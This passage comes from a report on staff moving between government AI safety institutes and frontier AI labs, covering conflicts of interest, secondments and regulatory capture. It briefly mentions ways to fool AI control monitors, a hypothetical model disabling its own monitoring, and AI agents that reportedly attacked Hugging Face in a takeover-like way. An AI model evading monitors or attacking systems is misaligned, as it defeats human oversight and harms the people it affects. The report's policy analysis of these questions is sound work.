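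Confidentiality duties also limit how far the institute can use what a recruit knows. AISI's researchers don't receive information about how companies train their top models, according to The Star. A recruit from one of those companies may have this information and may have signed an agreement not to share it. For example, she might know that her old team trained a safeguard on too few examples in languages other than English, but she couldn't tell her new colleagues. If she suggested testing the model in Welsh, she might be using the secret without stating it, and if she kept quiet, the institute might miss the flaw. She can freely use general skills, such as knowing how to get the most out of a model, but she may not be free to use the details of one company's systems, which are part of what makes a recent lab employee attractive to the institute.

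Friendships are harder to see than shares, and an institute can't require a recruit to give them up. Someone who led teams at two labs, as Irving did, will probably know people who work on the models that AISI tests. A company's engineer may explain a strange result more readily to a former colleague, but a harsh report might embarrass that same engineer. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, claims that hiring from DeepMind and other labs helped AISI build trust with companies. CEPA doesn't show how much of the trust came from the hires, or whether the companies trusted AISI to be competent or to be lenient.

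Some recruits may arrive with a grievance instead. Prominent staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI have resigned over safety in recent years, as Associated Press' *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reports. A tester who left because managers ignored a warning may look hardest for the problem the warning was about. This could expose a danger that a friendlier tester would miss, but the tester could also overstate a minor flaw, or spend time on an old dispute instead of examining a newer risk.

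If many recruits share Irving's unease about lab work, they will probably push the institute to be stricter, at least at first. Many at AISI turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars, according to The Star, so money is less likely to be their main concern. Their push for strictness may weaken over time, because some of the same people describe their work as a government "tour of duty", which suggests they see it as temporary.

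## People who leave the institutes for AI companies

AI companies are the obvious next employers for testers who leave the institutes, because they want the same skills and pay far more. The clearest cases so far come from the first leadership team of CAISI, which was then called the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists seven members of that team as of April 2024. At least two have since taken roles at a frontier developer. Elizabeth Kelly, the director, works for Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, has joined the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

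### Elizabeth Kelly

Kelly had advised President Biden on economic policy and helped develop his executive order on AI, as TIME reported when she became director in February 2024. NIST's *Elizabeth Kelly* describes her duties as leadership, management and coordination with the rest of government, so she managed the institute but did not run its tests.

During Elizabeth Kelly's year in charge, the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before release. She left on February 5, 2025, just over two weeks into President Trump's second term, according to Insurance Journal (2025). She is now Anthropic's Head of Beneficial Deployments. Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*, a short biography, confirms her job title but doesn't say when she started, so it doesn't show how long she waited between the two jobs.

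An official oversaw the agreement that let the government test a company's models, then went to work for that company. This looks bad, but she also reached an agreement with OpenAI, and the change of president is enough to explain why a former Biden adviser left when she did. Her new title suggests that she works on useful applications of AI, not on getting models through government tests.

Anyone trying to tell whether the prospect of a job influenced her would need to know when she and Anthropic first discussed one. They could also compare Anthropic's agreement with OpenAI's. Noticeably easier terms for Anthropic would be a reason to look further, though the two companies may simply have bargained differently.

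In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported fears that government layoffs could destroy CAISI, because most of its staff were still on probation and therefore easier to dismiss. A tester who applied to a lab that month may simply have wanted a secure job. Departures from the institute in early 2025 are therefore a poor guide to how often testers leave when their jobs are safe.

### Paul Christiano's path into government

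Christiano has moved in both directions. From 2017 to 2021 he led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and launched a project to test frontier models, which is now part of METR.

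In March 2024, before the government had announced his appointment to the institute, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over it. They feared that his association with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good, and with longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future, would compromise the institute's objectivity. The report relied on at least two anonymous sources, too few to show how many people shared the complaint.

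Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, which quotes an Ars Technica article from the following month, treats the staff opposition as a rumor. It also gives a second objection, that Christiano had put the chance of AI development ending in "doom" at 50%. Critics thought such forecasts were speculation and had no place at an agency devoted to careful measurement.

The reported worry in 2024 was that Christiano would be too alarmed about AI, not that he would go easy on OpenAI, his former employer. He has said that he had no OpenAI equity when he joined NIST and has none now, which removes the most obvious financial reason for leniency.

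### Christiano's seat on OpenAI's board

Christiano was CAISI's head of safety until 2026 and then became an adviser. On September 9, 2026, he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across all of OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit. According to the Foundation's own announcement, though, he is a full member of the Foundation's board but only a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group, the company that the Foundation controls.

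He has also not entirely left the government. The Foundation described him as a current senior technical adviser at CAISI and added in a footnote that in that role he would recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. The recusal from all evaluations matters because an OpenAI board member could also have an interest in how harshly CAISI judges Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Recusal can't affect what he learned before September, though. The Foundation praised his work on evaluating frontier models, including their national security capabilities, but didn't say in its announcement how he should treat anything he knows about competitors' models from that work.

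Christiano's main job is still at the Alignment Research Center, according to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), which presents three lectures he gave in late 2026. He is not an OpenAI employee.

Unlike CAISI, the committee can halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. It has this authority under an agreement that OpenAI reached with California's attorney general in 2025. Christiano may therefore be better placed to stop a dangerous release now than he was as a government official. But he would have to persuade other members of the committee, and outsiders may never learn about an argument that he lost.

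In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He said he was joining because OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion, and he called his decision neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

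Some people in AI safety objected that ties to OpenAI make researchers less willing to criticize it. So far, Christiano's public remarks have not become noticeably milder. In the lectures he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He also discussed how AI agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and argued that the attack had unfolded much as an attempted takeover would. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he argued in November that labs should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

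These remarks are some evidence that he still speaks critically while holding the seat, although he made them as a private individual and mostly criticized the whole industry. They don't show how he behaves in committee meetings. He has himself suggested a better standard, that the world should judge AI developers by behavior and results that outsiders can verify.

### Geoffrey Irving's departure from AISI

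Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, decided to start a nonprofit for alignment research rather than go back to a lab. He announced this in *Reflections on AISI*, about two years after he started at the institute, along with his return to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. He planned to continue advising AISI.

His time in government had also changed his mind about where safety research belongs. When he left DeepMind, he thought most of the safety work he wanted to do would fit better inside an AI developer, which has the computing power and full access to its own models. He now calls that "a bad take". He writes that some research does go most smoothly at a company, but that safety teams there tend to choose from a fairly narrow range of approaches, partly because of groupthink.

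Counting only moves to companies would leave out Irving and any other tester who left for a university or nonprofit. But leaving for a nonprofit doesn't always end a person's connection with the labs. Christiano works mainly at a nonprofit but now also has a role at OpenAI, and a research group may depend on a developer for money or access to models. One would need to know who funds Irving's organization before calling it independent of the companies whose models AISI tests.

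### The wider movement of officials

Far more people have left other parts of government for AI companies. The best-known count comes from the Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence over the US government. In August 2026 it published a list of more than 100 former senior Biden officials who had joined the AI industry. Its *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) gives totals for four companies.

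| Company | Former senior Biden officials |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 22 |
| Anthropic | 14 |
| Meta | 9 |
| Palantir | 3 |

These four companies account for 48 people, less than half of the list. The group's definition of the AI industry also includes chip manufacturers, defense contractors, lobbyists and investment firms. OpenAI and Anthropic together account for 36 of the officials, or roughly a third.

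Most of the people in the count never tested an AI model. The group names 13 of the officials whom the four companies hired, and its descriptions of their government work don't mention testing AI models. At OpenAI, for example, Katrina Mulligan came from a senior post in special operations policy at the Defense Department and now runs national security partnerships with the government. Two others had worked on the government's program to expand chip manufacturing. Anthropic's named hires came from the Department of Homeland Security and the National Security Council, and all of Meta's came from the State Department or the White House.

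Some of Anthropic's 14 had worked at the Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, but the group doesn't name Kelly among its examples.

The Revolving Door Project wants a future Democratic administration to keep these people out of senior posts, so it has a reason to define the industry broadly. It names its examples, so readers can check them. But it doesn't compare its totals with the number of senior officials who left government or the number who joined banks and law firms, so readers can't tell whether 100 is a lot. The list also covers only one administration.

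Companies also bring in former officials without employing them. OpenAI (2024) announced that Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, would join its board and its Safety and Security Committee, which Christiano later joined. The first members of Anthropic's national security advisory council included a former senator and a former deputy director of the CIA. In Britain, Matt Clifford stepped down as chair of ARIA, a public research agency, because of his job at Anthropic.

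These hires probably have more to do with government contracts and legislation than with model testing. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to the Revolving Door Project, not counting what they paid outside firms. A former diplomat can help a company influence a bill or find a government customer, but can't tell it how CAISI will test its next model, as a former CAISI tester might.

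### What a company gains from a former tester

The most ordinary benefit of hiring a former tester is their skill. Someone who has spent two years getting models to misbehave can do the same for a developer and train others to do it. That skill would be useful to the company even if the government stopped testing models.

Knowledge of the institute's unpublished test methods is more sensitive. Suppose a safeguard has 100 weak points and the institute's usual attacks can find 20 of them. A company that hires someone who knows these attacks could fix those 20 before the government sees the model. The model would then pass the test perfectly with the other 80 weak points still in place. The public would be somewhat safer, but the test would no longer measure how safe the model was. The public would gain much more if the company instead used the attacks as a starting point to search for related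 weaknesses.

Irving's account of AISI's work on control suggests what a tester might know. Control researchers look for ways to keep an AI system from causing harm even if the system is trying to. When AISI began this work, no developer had such defenses, so the institute's researchers built simulated ones and attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this general kind. Someone who had spent years attacking the simulated versions would probably know several ways to fool the real ones, and either company could use that knowledge to improve its monitor.

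Much of this knowledge goes out of date, however, because testers have to change their methods as models improve. Some of the methods are also public, since AISI publishes research and gives away its Inspect software. But other details are unpublished, such as the exact tasks in a private test or how long the testers usually keep trying before they stop.

The institutes also test models from competing developers before anyone else outside the company has seen them. A tester might learn that one company's next model is far better at finding software flaws, or that a certain trick gets past its filters. If she joins another lab the following month, she may keep every promise of confidentiality and still remember what she saw. Her new managers would pay a great deal for that information, and it could affect her answer when they ask whether to put more people on cyber research.

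AISI's researchers don't learn how companies train their top models, so a departing tester probably can't bring a competitor's training methods to her new employer. News that a model is unusually capable loses most of its value when the model comes out, so a waiting period between jobs could protect much of that information. A weakness in a competitor's safeguards may stay secret for longer, especially if several of its models share the same filter.

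These moves may harm the institutes even if no tester ever reveals anything. If Google DeepMind's managers suspect that the person testing their model will soon work for OpenAI, they may give the institute less time with the model or fewer technical details.

Former testers also have contacts at the institutes. They can informally ask an old colleague why a test is taking so long, or explain a poor result before it reaches a minister. How useful these contacts are depends on who still works there. A tester who left last month would know nearly everyone, but CAISI's leadership has changed several times since Kelly left, so her contacts among its leaders may be of little use by now.

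Credibility is the remaining benefit, and the most visible one in Christiano's case. He joined the board two months after the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI badly needed people to trust its oversight. Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, said that Christiano's government experience would strengthen that oversight. The company gains some of this credibility as soon as it announces the appointment, even if the new member never changes a decision.

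### What the public gains and loses

A former tester inside a company may find problems that the institute had no chance to see. Government testers usually get a model for a limited period close to its release, when fixing a deep flaw is expensive, while an employee can examine it throughout training. Former testers also bring experience of government testing, which few others qualified for this work have.

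The prospect of a lab job may also help the institutes to recruit. A talented graduate might accept £65,000 at AISI partly because two years there would lead to a much better-paid job. Without that prospect, some good applicants would go straight to a lab. But the same prospect could also distort how recruits test AI models while they are at the institute.

But the institute loses someone it has trained, along with their memory of earlier tests. If a model behaves oddly in 2027, a colleague who saw something similar in 2025 can help. In his farewell essay, Irving appealed for experienced researchers to come and do his job.

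Whether such a move helps or harms the public depends heavily on the person's new job. A former tester who runs safety tests at a lab, with enough authority to delay a launch, could do more for the public there than at an institute that can't block one. If the same person works in government relations instead, they stop testing for the public and become an unusually well-informed advocate for the company.

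### Departure rates and destinations

Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to publish how many of its technical staff leave each year or where they go. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISI had "experienced departures", but gave no number or destinations. Junior testers are harder to trace than Kelly or Christiano, because the only public record of their move to a lab may be an updated online profile.

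Without figures on how many testers leave for AI companies, it is hard to say whether these moves are rare or typical. AISI has about 100 technical staff. If they stayed for two years on average and the team remained the same size, about 50 would leave every year. If five of them joined frontier developers, the flow would be modest, but if 30 did, AISI would in effect be training staff for the companies it tests. Both figures are hypothetical, but AISI has published nothing that rules out either one.

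A useful count would follow people for a while after they leave, because a tester who spends six months at a university before joining a lab would otherwise be counted as having moved to academia. It would also separate testers from policy staff and record whether each person had recently tested their new employer's models. The institutes already have most of this information, since they know who tested what and when each person left. They could publish yearly totals without naming anyone, although at an office as small as CAISI, colleagues could probably guess who the people were.

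## Secondments, dual posts and shared professional networks

A tester who moves between a lab and an institute normally leaves one job before starting the other, but a tester on secondment or in a dual post keeps the first job.

### How a secondment works

When a developer lends a researcher to a government institute for a year, it may keep paying her, perhaps with a contribution from the institute, or she may take unpaid leave and draw a government salary. The institute normally directs her work, including what she tests and who reads her reports. But she has a right to return to the developer, where her managers will decide her next role and raise.

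A company can promote or dismiss an employee on secondment, but not someone who has left. A former employee may still own shares or have friends there, but he can sell the shares, and some of the friendships will probably fade. The secondee remains tied to her company for the whole posting. If she reports a flaw in March that delays its new model, by September she may be working for the people whose launch she held up, and this may occur to her even if nobody threatens her.

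Secondments have advantages for an institute. Someone who would never resign from a lab for a government salary might come for a year, and her knowledge of how labs build models would be nearly up to date. When she returns to the lab, she may also persuade her colleagues to take the government's findings more seriously.

There appears to be no public record of a frontier developer seconding an employee to AISI or CAISI. That isn't strong evidence that it has never happened, because AISI has advertised posts as secondments and neither institute seems to publish a list of its secondees.

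The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 is the main US law for borrowing staff from outside the federal government. It lets federal agencies take people from state and local governments, universities and some nonprofits, usually for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more. The agency and the home employer negotiate who pays. The Act excludes most for-profit employers, so CAISI could use it to borrow a university professor but not a researcher from Anthropic. The professor may still have research funding from an AI lab.

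### The US Tech Force

A newer American program, the US Tech Force, does let companies lend their employees. The Trump administration launched it in December 2025 to bring technologists into government for one or two years, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's personnel agency, runs it. The program mainly recruits early-career engineers, but it also seeks more than 100 managers from partner companies, which include OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026). When OPM added more companies, it said that partners nominate employees for temporary service and help Tech Force alumni find private-sector jobs afterwards.

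OPM's director, Scott Kupor, told reporters at the launch of the US Tech Force that the managers "effectively take a leave of absence" from their companies and become full-time government employees. They don't have to sell their shares, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025).

The managers' unvested shares were a harder problem. A criminal statute bars federal employees from accepting outside pay for their government work. If a manager's shares vested during a year in government, the company might seem to be paying a federal official.

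The Justice Department decided that it is generally legal for an employee's company shares to keep vesting while the employee is on unpaid leave to work for a federal agency. *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) considers a hypothetical employee of "Company A" who received shares in December 2024 that vest quarterly over three years, and who starts 12 months of unpaid leave in January 2026 to work for an agency. The department reasoned that the shares rewarded earlier work for the company, and that the company would also let them vest during other kinds of leave.

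If the award were worth $600,000, the employee would receive $50,000 in shares every quarter, or $200,000 during the year in government. Another $200,000 would vest the following year, but an employee who left Company A to stay in government would lose it, before counting any difference in salary. The value of the shares would also rise and fall with the company's value, whereas Ian Hogarth's payout for his Anthropic shares was fixed.

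The legal reasoning rests on assumptions that would fit a testing institute badly. OPM asked the Justice Department to assume that Tech Force members would recuse themselves from any matter affecting their own company, and said members would work on separate technology projects rather than make policy. Company A was a large, publicly traded firm with many kinds of customers. The department did not consider complications from start-up shares, and OpenAI was still private at the time.

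The department weighed six factors, including whether the agency had substantial dealings with the company and whether the employee could influence the government on the company's behalf. Lending an OpenAI employee to CAISI would raise concerns on both of these points, because CAISI is small and a handful of developers build the models it tests. The department suggested that a company with an unusually strong relationship to an agency might choose to refuse leave for work there, but didn't think the law required the company to refuse. Under the opinion, a lab secondment to CAISI would therefore be doubtful but not forbidden.

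In *Pounding the Rock at OPM* (2026), Kupor argued that the government was forcing people to choose between public and private careers. He wrote that less than 2% of the American workforce works for the federal government, and that nearly everyone OPM would want to recruit from companies has unvested pay. He thought asking them to forfeit it would be unworkable. He also pointed out that the department's reasoning wasn't limited to the Tech Force, and promised more exchange programs. Fortune (2026) reported that Kupor had separately said OPM would set up guardrails against conflicts of interest.

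Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW that the bigger danger came from a different law, which bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. Tech Force members help the government adopt AI, and Painter said a manager who owns AI stock and advises agencies on AI would have been "a no-go" in the Bush administration. Cynthia Brown of the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington asked why the government, having recently pushed out technologists, was replacing them with people who might still be beholden to a company.

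Kupor is probably right that few managers would come if they had to forfeit their shares. But Painter's worry is serious because the shares matter that much to them. Recusal could work for a manager from a payroll-software company who spends a year repairing a tax website. It would be much harder for an OpenAI manager whose government job was to advise on AI.

### Staff lent to the British technology department

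The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which used to run AISI, has also hosted staff from outside organizations. The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank and consulting firm, and the Ellison Institute of Technology sent senior staff to work there, according to openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*. So did Faculty, the British AI company in which Hogarth had owned a stake.

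In one case, the Tony Blair Institute hired a senior civil servant who led the government's AI program, then seconded that person straight back to the same job. The civil servant's daily work may hardly have changed, but they now had an outside employer to return to. openDemocracy described this as a potential loophole in the rules that stop former civil servants from using their connections to lobby old colleagues. Those rules apply to people who leave, and this person had formally left but still worked with the same colleagues.

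None of the three organizations is a frontier developer, and the department did much besides running AISI. But these cases show that it accepted outside staff in AI policy jobs. If it had also accepted a lab employee on secondment to AISI, the public might have learned of it only from a journalist.

### Matt Clifford's two jobs

Matt Clifford held the best-documented dual post. He helped set up the government taskforce that became AISI and the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. He later wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, and in January 2025 he became the prime minister's adviser on it. He had sold his shares in Faculty by February 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2024). He gave up the adviser's job later in 2025.

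Clifford had also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk science, since its founding in 2022. In early September 2026 he joined Anthropic as managing director of international affairs, to lead its work with governments outside North America. Anthropic told The Stack that he would report to the chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, in a policy and global affairs team of 70. He planned to remain ARIA's chair.

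ARIA is a customer of Anthropic and holds commercial licenses from it and other AI providers, so Clifford would have chaired a public agency while working for one of its suppliers. ARIA doesn't regulate Anthropic or test its models.

On September 4 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest". She asked how the government had assessed the conflict before letting Clifford keep both jobs, and whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal to solve.

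The government had looked at the conflict in advance. An ARIA spokesperson said the business department had formally reviewed the arrangement and agreed "robust mitigations", which included Clifford stepping back from any ARIA business where a conflict could arise. Anthropic said he took no part in ARIA's commercial discussions with the company and could not see them. ARIA's executives handled those discussions with outside lawyers, behind an ethical wall, which is a set of rules that keeps someone away from the information and decisions on a matter. The Next Web, which described these defenses, noted that nobody had accused Clifford of doing anything improper and that no evidence suggested he had.

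If Clifford followed the rule that he must stay out of Anthropic's contract, it protected the license negotiations, but it may not have covered everything else he could learn as ARIA's chair. Much of the research that ARIA funds is related to AI, and a chair may hear about a promising idea, or the team behind it, long before anyone publishes it. Anthropic might want to hire that team or start work on the same idea. In her letter, Onwurah asked how the government would prevent the sharing, "intentional or otherwise", of valuable information that ARIA obtains through its funding. The rule about Anthropic's contract wouldn't prevent such sharing.

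Clifford resigned as chair on Monday, September 7, three days after the date of the letter. He said he didn't want his new role to distract from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out.

When Matt Clifford resigned as Aria chair over his Anthropic role, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, asked him to stay until November 6 while the government looked for a successor. *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Jones, 2026) reports that he agreed, "with appropriate safeguards against potential conflicts in place". He planned to hold both the Aria and Anthropic roles for another two months, under safeguards that the public hadn't seen.

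Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business and trade committee, wrote to Reynolds on the day of the resignation. His letter, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), asked when Clifford had told Reynolds about the Anthropic job, what criteria the department had used to approve the dual post, and whether it would publish its assessment. Byrne also complained that the department hadn't told his committee directly about the resignation. He asked for a reply by September 11 and Onwurah by September 18, but neither reply appears to be public. Outsiders therefore have only assurances from ARIA and Anthropic that the wall worked, and both organizations had an interest in giving them.

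Clifford's move is only indirectly relevant to AISI, because he was not testing models and had stopped advising the prime minister the year before he joined Anthropic. He gave up the ARIA chair, but he still knows how ministers think about AI companies, and Anthropic hired him to deal with governments. Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy argued that someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company soon after leaving government can weaken the state's position when it later wants to argue for caution.

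### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to bring independent evaluators into their labs before releasing new models. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), these embedded evaluators would have "employee-like" privileges. This is close to a secondment in reverse, since the tester works inside the company but answers to an outside employer. Bank supervisors have long stationed examiners inside large banks in a similar way.

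Employee-like access could ease the limits on time and information that AISI and CAISI face. An embedded evaluator could arrive months before a release, read internal test results, and ask an engineer why a safeguard failed. Kalkar and colleagues report that developers have often limited what outside evaluators can see and given them very little time.

The evaluator's independence would depend on who pays her and who decides what she can publish. Outside evaluations now generally happen because a company allows or buys them, so the company sets the terms. After making its promise, Anthropic partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. Disagreements over publishing findings have already arisen.

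Suppose an embedded evaluator finds after three months that a model can disable its own monitoring. If her contract lets her publish the finding, the company has to explain itself. Otherwise, she can only warn the managers, and the company can still tell the public that an independent evaluator worked there. In that case, she would know more about the danger than an AISI tester but be less free to discuss it.

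Kalkar and colleagues also worry that embedding will make it normal for companies to decide how outsiders test them. Several of these researchers work for organizations that promote independent evaluation, so they have a professional interest in stronger rules for it. Their concern is still reasonable, because a company can withdraw a voluntary promise of access, just as it can withdraw a model from AISI.

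The promises cover independent evaluators in general and don't require either company to host government testers. They could still affect the institutes by creating more jobs for people with the same skills as the institutes' staff. New laws will add to the demand. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, and California created an official designation in September 2026 for organizations that verify AI systems. A draft federal bill would give CAISI the main role in licensing such organizations. CAISI's staff might then have to decide whether to license a firm they hoped to join, even if none of them wanted to work at a lab.

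### Shared workplaces, funders and training

Testers and lab employees often have ties that don't appear in any employment contract, and old research papers are some of the clearest evidence of them. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei wrote *AI safety via debate* while all three worked at OpenAI. Irving later took a senior post at AISI and Christiano at CAISI, and Amodei now runs Anthropic. In 2017 Christiano and Amodei also wrote a paper on learning from human preferences with Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind.

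Co-authorship shows that people once worked closely together, but not that they are still friends or that they agree. Researchers who have argued over a paper for months may be unusually willing to criticize each other. But a former co-author is easier to call than a stranger, and a lab's chief executive could probably reach the institutes' senior scientists without an introduction.

Younger researchers meet through training programs. MATS, one of the best known, pairs people new to AI safety with experienced mentors, who have included staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI. A participant may spend a few months with a mentor from a lab, then apply to AISI with that mentor's reference. A count of former lab employees would not include this participant, who never worked for the lab.

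Funding creates another connection. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has supported both MATS and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank close to AISI. It also gave OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017, when OpenAI was a small nonprofit. Coefficient Giving's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. A donor who has had a stake in a lab may therefore have supported much of a researcher's career, even if the researcher has no personal stake in one.

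Many academics also have ties to technology companies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that most academic computer scientists have at some point received money from a Big Tech company or worked for one. This measure is very broad, counting a small research award the same as ten years of employment, and many Big Tech jobs have nothing to do with frontier models. Still, an institute would be unlikely to avoid industry ties just by hiring professors.

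### Interviews about industry influence

In January and February 2024, Kevin Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a study of how companies influence policymakers. Two interviews were with people who worked or had worked for Congress, five with academics and researchers, six with American think tanks, advocacy groups and funders, and four with European and British experts. The researchers did not approach anyone then employed by a company that develops general-purpose models.

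They showed the interviewees a list of ways an industry can influence policy, asked which mattered most in AI, and invited additions. These came up most often.

| Channel of influence | What it means | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing policy through university research | 10 |
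| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing them selectively | 9 |
| Status | Officials deferring to prestigious executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing policy through the press | 7 |

Some interviewees didn't consider the revolving door a major problem yet, while others expected it to grow once there were AI rules to interpret. One compared AI to the nuclear industry of the 1950s, because most credible experts either had ties to the industry or were likely to seek work there after government. Most of the concrete examples involved lobbyists who used to work for Congress, and none involved testers at an institute.

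In the interviews, one expert said that some government roles have no public funding, and Wei and colleagues note that companies can fill the gap. A former congressional staffer thought that extra technical experts in congressional offices sometimes made the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. The experts may have been biased, or they may have understood the technology well enough to see that a proposed rule wouldn't work.

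Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about the industry's influence. None suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry the way some scholars believe financial regulators identified with banks.

Seventeen interviews can show which concerns experts had, but not how often companies succeed. The list of channels may have prompted some of the answers. The interviews also took place when AISI was about three months old and the American institute had not yet reached its first testing agreements, so the interviewees could hardly have judged how closely testers identified with the labs.

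### Shared beliefs and shared commercial interests

Irving, Christiano and many safety researchers at the labs believe that advanced AI could do enormous harm. Testers who believe that a model could help to kill thousands of people have a strong reason to test it hard, whoever built it. A shared commercial interest is different, because a tester who will return to the company in six months, or whose shares are still vesting, has a reason to go easy on that company's model.

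Shared beliefs and commercial interests should affect an institute's work in visibly different ways. Shared beliefs would mostly affect which dangers it tests for. Testers who learned about AI risk from the same mentors as the labs' safety teams might spend months on biological weapons and no time on whether a model discriminates against job applicants. A commercial interest would be more likely to lead testers to treat one company more gently than its competitors.

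Some people in AI safety think that a careful developer should stay ahead of careless ones. A tester with this view might hesitate to delay a release by the lab she trusts most, because a delay would help a competitor she trusts less. Her hesitation would benefit the lab as much as if she owned its shares, even though she would gain nothing personally.

Critics see industry influence as broad and already severe. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues identify 249 instances of what they consider mechanisms of capture and argue that the public should treat capture as an emergency. The most common categories are shaping the debate and avoiding or contesting existing laws, rather than exchanging staff. On this view, a lab that has already persuaded people which risks are worth testing for may not need contacts at an institute. Several experts in Wei and colleagues' study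 also worried that companies steer officials towards some problems and away from others.

A defender of the institutes could answer that people sometimes agree because the evidence is good. Wei and colleagues' definition of capture requires an outcome against the public interest as well as industry influence. By that definition, AISI is not captured if it tests for cyberattacks because lab researchers were the first to notice that models could help with them, and were right.

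There is also some evidence that companies don't dominate every channel open to them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,664 public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and legal sources. The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments alone let an industry control what officials know. Unlike public comments, though, conversations between testers and their former colleagues at labs leave no record that others can read and answer.

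An institute can limit conflicts of interest by asking testers to sell their shares and by refusing secondees, but it can't ask testers to stop believing what their mentors taught them, and it might not want to if the mentors were right. It could instead have people from other backgrounds help choose the tests. A specialist in employment discrimination or hospital safety may know little about training models, but is more likely to ask about a danger that the labs' safety teams and their former colleagues have overlooked.

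## How past and future employers could affect a tester's judgment

Economists and legal scholars offer four main explanations of how the revolving door could change an official's behavior. Under the quid pro quo hypothesis, officials are lenient with companies that may later hire them. Under the schooling hypothesis, they master difficult rules and apply them strictly because companies will pay for that expertise. Under the signaling hypothesis, they do impressive work to show employers their ability. Under cultural capture, they come to share the industry's outlook, whether or not they want a job there. A tester at AISI who hopes to work for Anthropic could therefore test its models too leniently or unusually strictly.

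In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally capture their regulators, acquiring regulation that works mainly for their benefit. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites him in warning that large technology companies would probably shape any rules meant to restrain them. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, give the usual reasoning, that a regulated industry is better organized than the public and has more to offer its regulators. They also note that some commentators strongly disagree.

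*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006), a review of this research, describes a three-level model of a government, an agency and a firm. The firm knows things the government doesn't, such as its true costs. The agency sometimes discovers them and can then report them or keep quiet. The firm profits if the agency keeps quiet, and the government can't easily tell an agency that found nothing from one that hid what it found. The model fits the AI institutes fairly well if ministers are the government, AISI is the agency, a developer is the firm and the hidden information is a dangerous capability.

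Dal Bó's review also covers models in which firms lobby officials with information or pressure them, neither of which requires a job offer. For example, a rule against ever working for a lab would not reduce AISI's dependence on access that labs grant voluntarily.

### Quid pro quo

In Brezis and Weiss (1997), a firm wants to capture its regulator when the profit from lax regulation exceeds the cost of doing so. Open bribes are dangerous, so the firm offers the regulator a job after they leave office, at a higher wage than they could earn elsewhere, with the extra pay serving as an implicit bribe.

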